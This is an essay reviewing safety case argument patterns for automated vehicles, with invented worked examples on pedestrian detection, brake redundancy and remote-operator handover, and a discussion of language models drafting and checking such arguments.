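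Loba and colleagues, whose general structure for automated vehicles also includes a soundness argument, use the same form of reasoning for statistics on the vehicle's overall performance and for individual driving scenarios. In both cases, developers define a criterion for acceptable risk, show that the vehicle meets it, and show that it continues to do so in service.

A much narrower proposal concerns vehicles that take instructions in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, consider earlier approaches unsuitable because a passenger's instruction can itself create a hazard, for example by telling the vehicle to reverse towards a pedestrian. They offer one pattern for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Their example is SimLingo, a research system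 that drives in a simulator. They analyse it in nine situations, including intersections, overtaking, slowing down and reversing.

A new hazard doesn't necessarily need a new pattern. An author could put "the vehicle obeys an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian" into the blank of any pattern for arguing over hazards. Pairing the two claims is more useful, because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but ignore a passenger who shouted "stop". However, Yu and colleagues justify the second claim by the need to reach the destination without too many penalty points in the simulator, which is a weak safety reason. Their nine situations also overlap, since a vehicle can slow down at an intersection, so an assessor could easily count the same evidence twice.

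### One pattern, three topics

Hawkins and Kelly's high-level pattern includes the strategy "Argument over each hazard to which {software Y} may contribute". With "subsystem" in place of "software", an author could try it on any part of a vehicle:

- Goal: The contribution of {subsystem} to the vehicle's hazards is acceptable.
  - Context: A list of the hazards to which {subsystem} may contribute.
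  - Assumption: The engineers have correctly identified all the vehicle's hazards.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard on the list.
    - Subgoal, repeated for each hazard: The contribution of {subsystem} to {hazard} is acceptably managed.

The following table fills in this pattern for three topics. The details and the numbers after it are invented.

| | Pedestrian detection | Brake hardware | Handover to a remote operator |
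|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Missed pedestrian; late detection; false alarm that causes sudden braking | Loss of braking; braking without a command; uneven braking | No request for help; lost connection; late reply; wrong instruction |
| Evidence | Error rates in recorded and simulated scenes | Bench tests, failure records, analysis of how faults combine | Trials with operators, network logs, staffing records |
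| Inference | From sampled scenes to the operating domain | From failure rates of parts to failure of the brakes | From behaviour in trials to behaviour at work |
| Relation between subclaims | A trade-off between misses and false alarms | Shared parts and causes | Stages in a sequence |
| Main doubt | Whether unrecognised features of scenes cause misses | Whether one cause can disable both brake circuits | Whether operators will be as alert and available as in the trials |

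The detector reports a pedestrian when its score for an object exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose tests show that a low threshold misses 0.1% of pedestrians and causes a false alarm every 100 kilometres, while a high threshold misses 1% and causes a false alarm every 10,000 kilometres. An author who cites the low-threshold test for missed pedestrians and the high-threshold test for false alarms has good evidence for each subgoal, but neither setting satisfies both.

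The brakes have two circuits, either of which can stop the vehicle. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both circuits, such as contaminated brake fluid. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in a million, a hundred times as high. Engineers may have decades of records for the individual parts, so most of the doubt is about that 1%.

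For a remote handover to succeed, the vehicle has to request help, the connection has to work, the operator has to answer in time, and the instruction has to be right. If these steps succeed 99.5%, 99.8%, 98% and 99% of the time, each given that the earlier steps worked, the whole handover succeeds about 96.3% of the time. The vehicle needs a safe way to stop in the remaining cases.

Operator workload can also cause delays that tests of a single vehicle can't reveal. If one operator looks after ten vehicles and each needs two minutes of help an hour, the operator spends 18 minutes of every hour on the other nine. About 30% of requests will therefore have to wait, and more will wait if a storm causes several vehicles to need help at once.

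### Why a general pattern is hard to define

Kelly and McDermid wanted to record elements and themes that authors could adapt without fixed rules, rather than create whole reusable safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) take a similar view of safety cases for advanced AI. They object to a proposal to turn arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are meant to allow flexible arguments for a particular context.

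One pattern might not suit every topic, for at least five reasons. Some appear in published work, and others follow from the three-topic comparison.

| Reason | Basis |
|---|---|
| Evidence differs in kind | Published by Hawkins and Kelly for software and by Odu for system documents |
| The rule for combining confidence depends on the subject | Inferred |
| Context does not transfer | Published by Kelly and McDermid |
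| Dependencies cross topics | Published by Kelly and McDermid for functions; inferred for whole topics |
| A pattern broad enough for every topic says little about any of them | Inferred |

Differences in evidence limit how much detail a pattern can contain, but they don't rule out a general pattern. Hawkins and Kelly expect support to vary between systems while the core claims stay the same. Odu describes the work this creates for experts, who have to extract facts from very different kinds of document and fill in the pattern's blanks by hand.

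Differences in inference are a more serious obstacle. One of Denney and Pai's patterns divides a claim about failure hazards by physical component. They reason that a system failure is under control if all its contributing component failures are under control. That suits the brakes, but a detector can miss a pedestrian while every component works as designed. An author could fill in the whole pattern for the detector and still leave out its main hazard. Denney and Pai do restrict the pattern mainly to failure hazards, so an author who reads the description should notice the problem.

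The objection about combining confidence is only partly right. In all three topics, the top goal requires every hazard to be under control. The topics differ in how the subgoals depend on each other and how the support below them combines. For example, either brake circuit can stop the vehicle, but every stage of a handover has to work. A general pattern could leave the relation blank and require the author to justify how they fill it in. GSN has no special symbol for such a blank, but the author could give the explanation in an ordinary justification.

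The problem of context has the best published support. Kelly and McDermid say that a pattern for complying with an aerospace or nuclear regulator's principles can't easily or usefully be reused in another industry. Their own pattern for reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" applies only where people accept that principle, and using the pattern also requires definitions of tolerable risk and disproportionate cost.

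Suppose a driverless vehicle injures people slightly more often than competent human drivers do, and any improvement would cost far more than it was worth. If the regulator considered the remaining risk tolerable, the safety case's author could complete Kelly and McDermid's pattern, but the vehicle would still fail the UN requirement to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A clear description of where the pattern applies would prevent this mistake, but only if the author read it.

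Dependencies between topics are harder to deal with because each team may do its own work correctly. Suppose the detection team has to find pedestrians at least 30 metres away, and the brake team has to provide a deceleration of at least 3.5 metres per second squared on wet roads. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and with half a second before the brakes act, the stopping distance is

$$13.9\times0.5+\frac{13.9^2}{2\times3.5}\approx 35\text{ metres}.$$

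The vehicle can still hit the pedestrian even if both teams meet their requirements. Kelly and McDermid's functional pattern would at least require a claim that the interactions are not hazardous. But whoever writes the safety case still has to find the interactions, and 20 topics make 190 pairs to consider.

A road test may also support claims about different topics, such as detection and braking. Denney and Pai's strict definition of an argument doesn't allow separate goals to share evidence, but they acknowledge that goals in real arguments often do, and that a looser definition would permit it.

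The last reason, that a general pattern contains very little, is easy to overstate, because even a simple pattern can show that something is missing, as engineers found when they tried the software catalogue on a driverless military vehicle. Still, the versions for the three topics share only a list of hazards, an assumption, a strategy and the form of a subgoal, which most safety engineers could write without help.

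### The case for general patterns

Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues argue in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* that developers have to support the same fundamental claims for all safety-related software, but that how they support those claims differs between systems. They tried the catalogue on two real projects that differed in technology, stage of development and staff experience.

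The first was the control software for Wildcat, a prototype all-terrain vehicle built by BAE Systems. When Wildcat loses its GPS signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors, whose errors can keep growing in a long tunnel. One safety requirement was to keep to the last good path until the signal returned. To use the patterns, the team had to state how the software could contribute to a collision. The requirement didn't include this, so the team restated the problem as a failure of the software to plan a safe path after losing GPS. This gave them a specific claim to argue and clarified which part of the requirement applied to software.

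The second project was an aircraft system with a controller and a separate safety monitor, which blocks any command that would break a safety rule. Its developers had planned to test each small unit of code, but those tests would show only that the code matched the detailed design. If a safety rule had been misinterpreted in the design, the code could pass every test and still break the rule. The patterns exposed this gap because they require evidence about the safety rules at every tier. The team also found that the developers had looked for new kinds of failure in the software architecture but needed to do the same at other levels of design.

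These findings are useful, particularly because both teams made them early, when changes are cheaper, but they are weaker evidence that the patterns apply generally. The researchers who designed the patterns also judged the results, and they didn't compare the patterns with a simpler aid such as a checklist. The Wildcat study covered one aspect of one hazard and stopped before the team would have presented evidence. Both projects concerned software, so they don't show whether the patterns would help with brake hardware or the training of remote operators. Hawkins and colleagues found the patterns fairly easy to understand but reported some initial confusion and wanted clearer instructions for large safety cases.

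Types of reasoning may generalise better than subject matter. Several steps recur in the three-topic comparison, and each raises the same question wherever it occurs. The examples below are invented.

| Reasoning step | Question for the author | Pedestrian detection | Brake hardware | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a claim by a list | Is the list complete, and do its items affect each other? | Fewer misses may mean more false alarms | A leak may cause both weak and uneven braking | A slow connection may also make the reply late |
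| Generalise from a sample | Does the sample resemble actual service? | The recordings may lack winter scenes | A taxi may brake far more often than the test vehicle | Trials may not include quiet night shifts |
| Rely on a backup | Can one cause disable both? | Heavy rain may affect two sensors | Contaminated fluid may affect both circuits | A network fault may cut off both operators |

A small catalogue organised this way could apply to all three topics even though their evidence differs. Lee and colleagues' types of argument are based on a similar idea, as are the subjective-logic methods in which the calculation depends on the type of reasoning. Authors could use the catalogue to find the right question, but they would still need someone who knows about brakes or shift work to answer it. Authors might also disagree about which step they were looking at. Loba and colleagues consider the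 structure of an argument inherently subjective, and therefore recommend stating assumptions and background knowledge explicitly.

### Evidence on reuse

*A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) identified 92 studies from January 2003 to October 2023. The average number of studies rose from four a year in 2009–2013 to eight a year in 2014–2018, and machine learning and ethics have since emerged as topics. The University of York, where the idea of patterns began, contributed 65 authors, about three times as many as any other institution. These counts don't measure how often practitioners use patterns.

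The public collection that includes the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Overview of the Tiered Safety Argument Patterns* has 24 patterns, of which 17 concern software and none is specifically about machine learning or human supervision. A safety case author could use the patterns for fault-tree evidence, safety margins and diverse arguments when writing about brakes, but would have to write most of the detailed argument for pedestrian detection or remote operation from scratch. The club warns that some of the material needs updating to match the current GSN standard.

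The benefit to safety is much less certain. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of about two decades of work, found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about system safety. The more recent proposals by Lee and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues each include a case study, which shows that people can apply the method but not that it leads to better safety cases. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same vehicle documents and giving only one group a pattern. The documents should include some hazards that fit the pattern and some that don't, because a pattern might help engineers find the first kind but distract them from the second.

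Odu tested whether two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, could fill in patterns automatically for five systems, including an underwater robot and a pump that delivers pain medication. Some prompts added information about the subject, formal rules describing the pattern, or a worked example. The models could produce arguments that followed the patterns, but they had trouble with some pattern-specific relationships and did worse than human experts. Odu therefore recommends that people and models share the work. Both models are now far behind the best available, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

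The scoring method would also be a problem for newer models. Odu compared the generated arguments with human-made ones using exact matches, overlapping word sequences and similarity of meaning, and had people rate how reasonable some of the arguments were. "The two brake circuits share no components" and "The two brake circuits share some components" have nearly all their words in common, but only the first supports a claim of independence. A model could also score lower for writing a better argument than the human author did.

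Language models could also help with checking. *LLMs as Judges* describes turning review criteria into formal rules for prompts, and recommends keeping a person involved. But a model that checks only whether an argument follows its pattern would miss a false statement that fits the pattern. A better test of both writing and reviewing would be to remove a necessary fact from the documents, such as whether the brake circuits share a fluid reservoir. The writing model should then leave the claim that the circuits are independent undeveloped, and the reviewing model should object if it doesn't.
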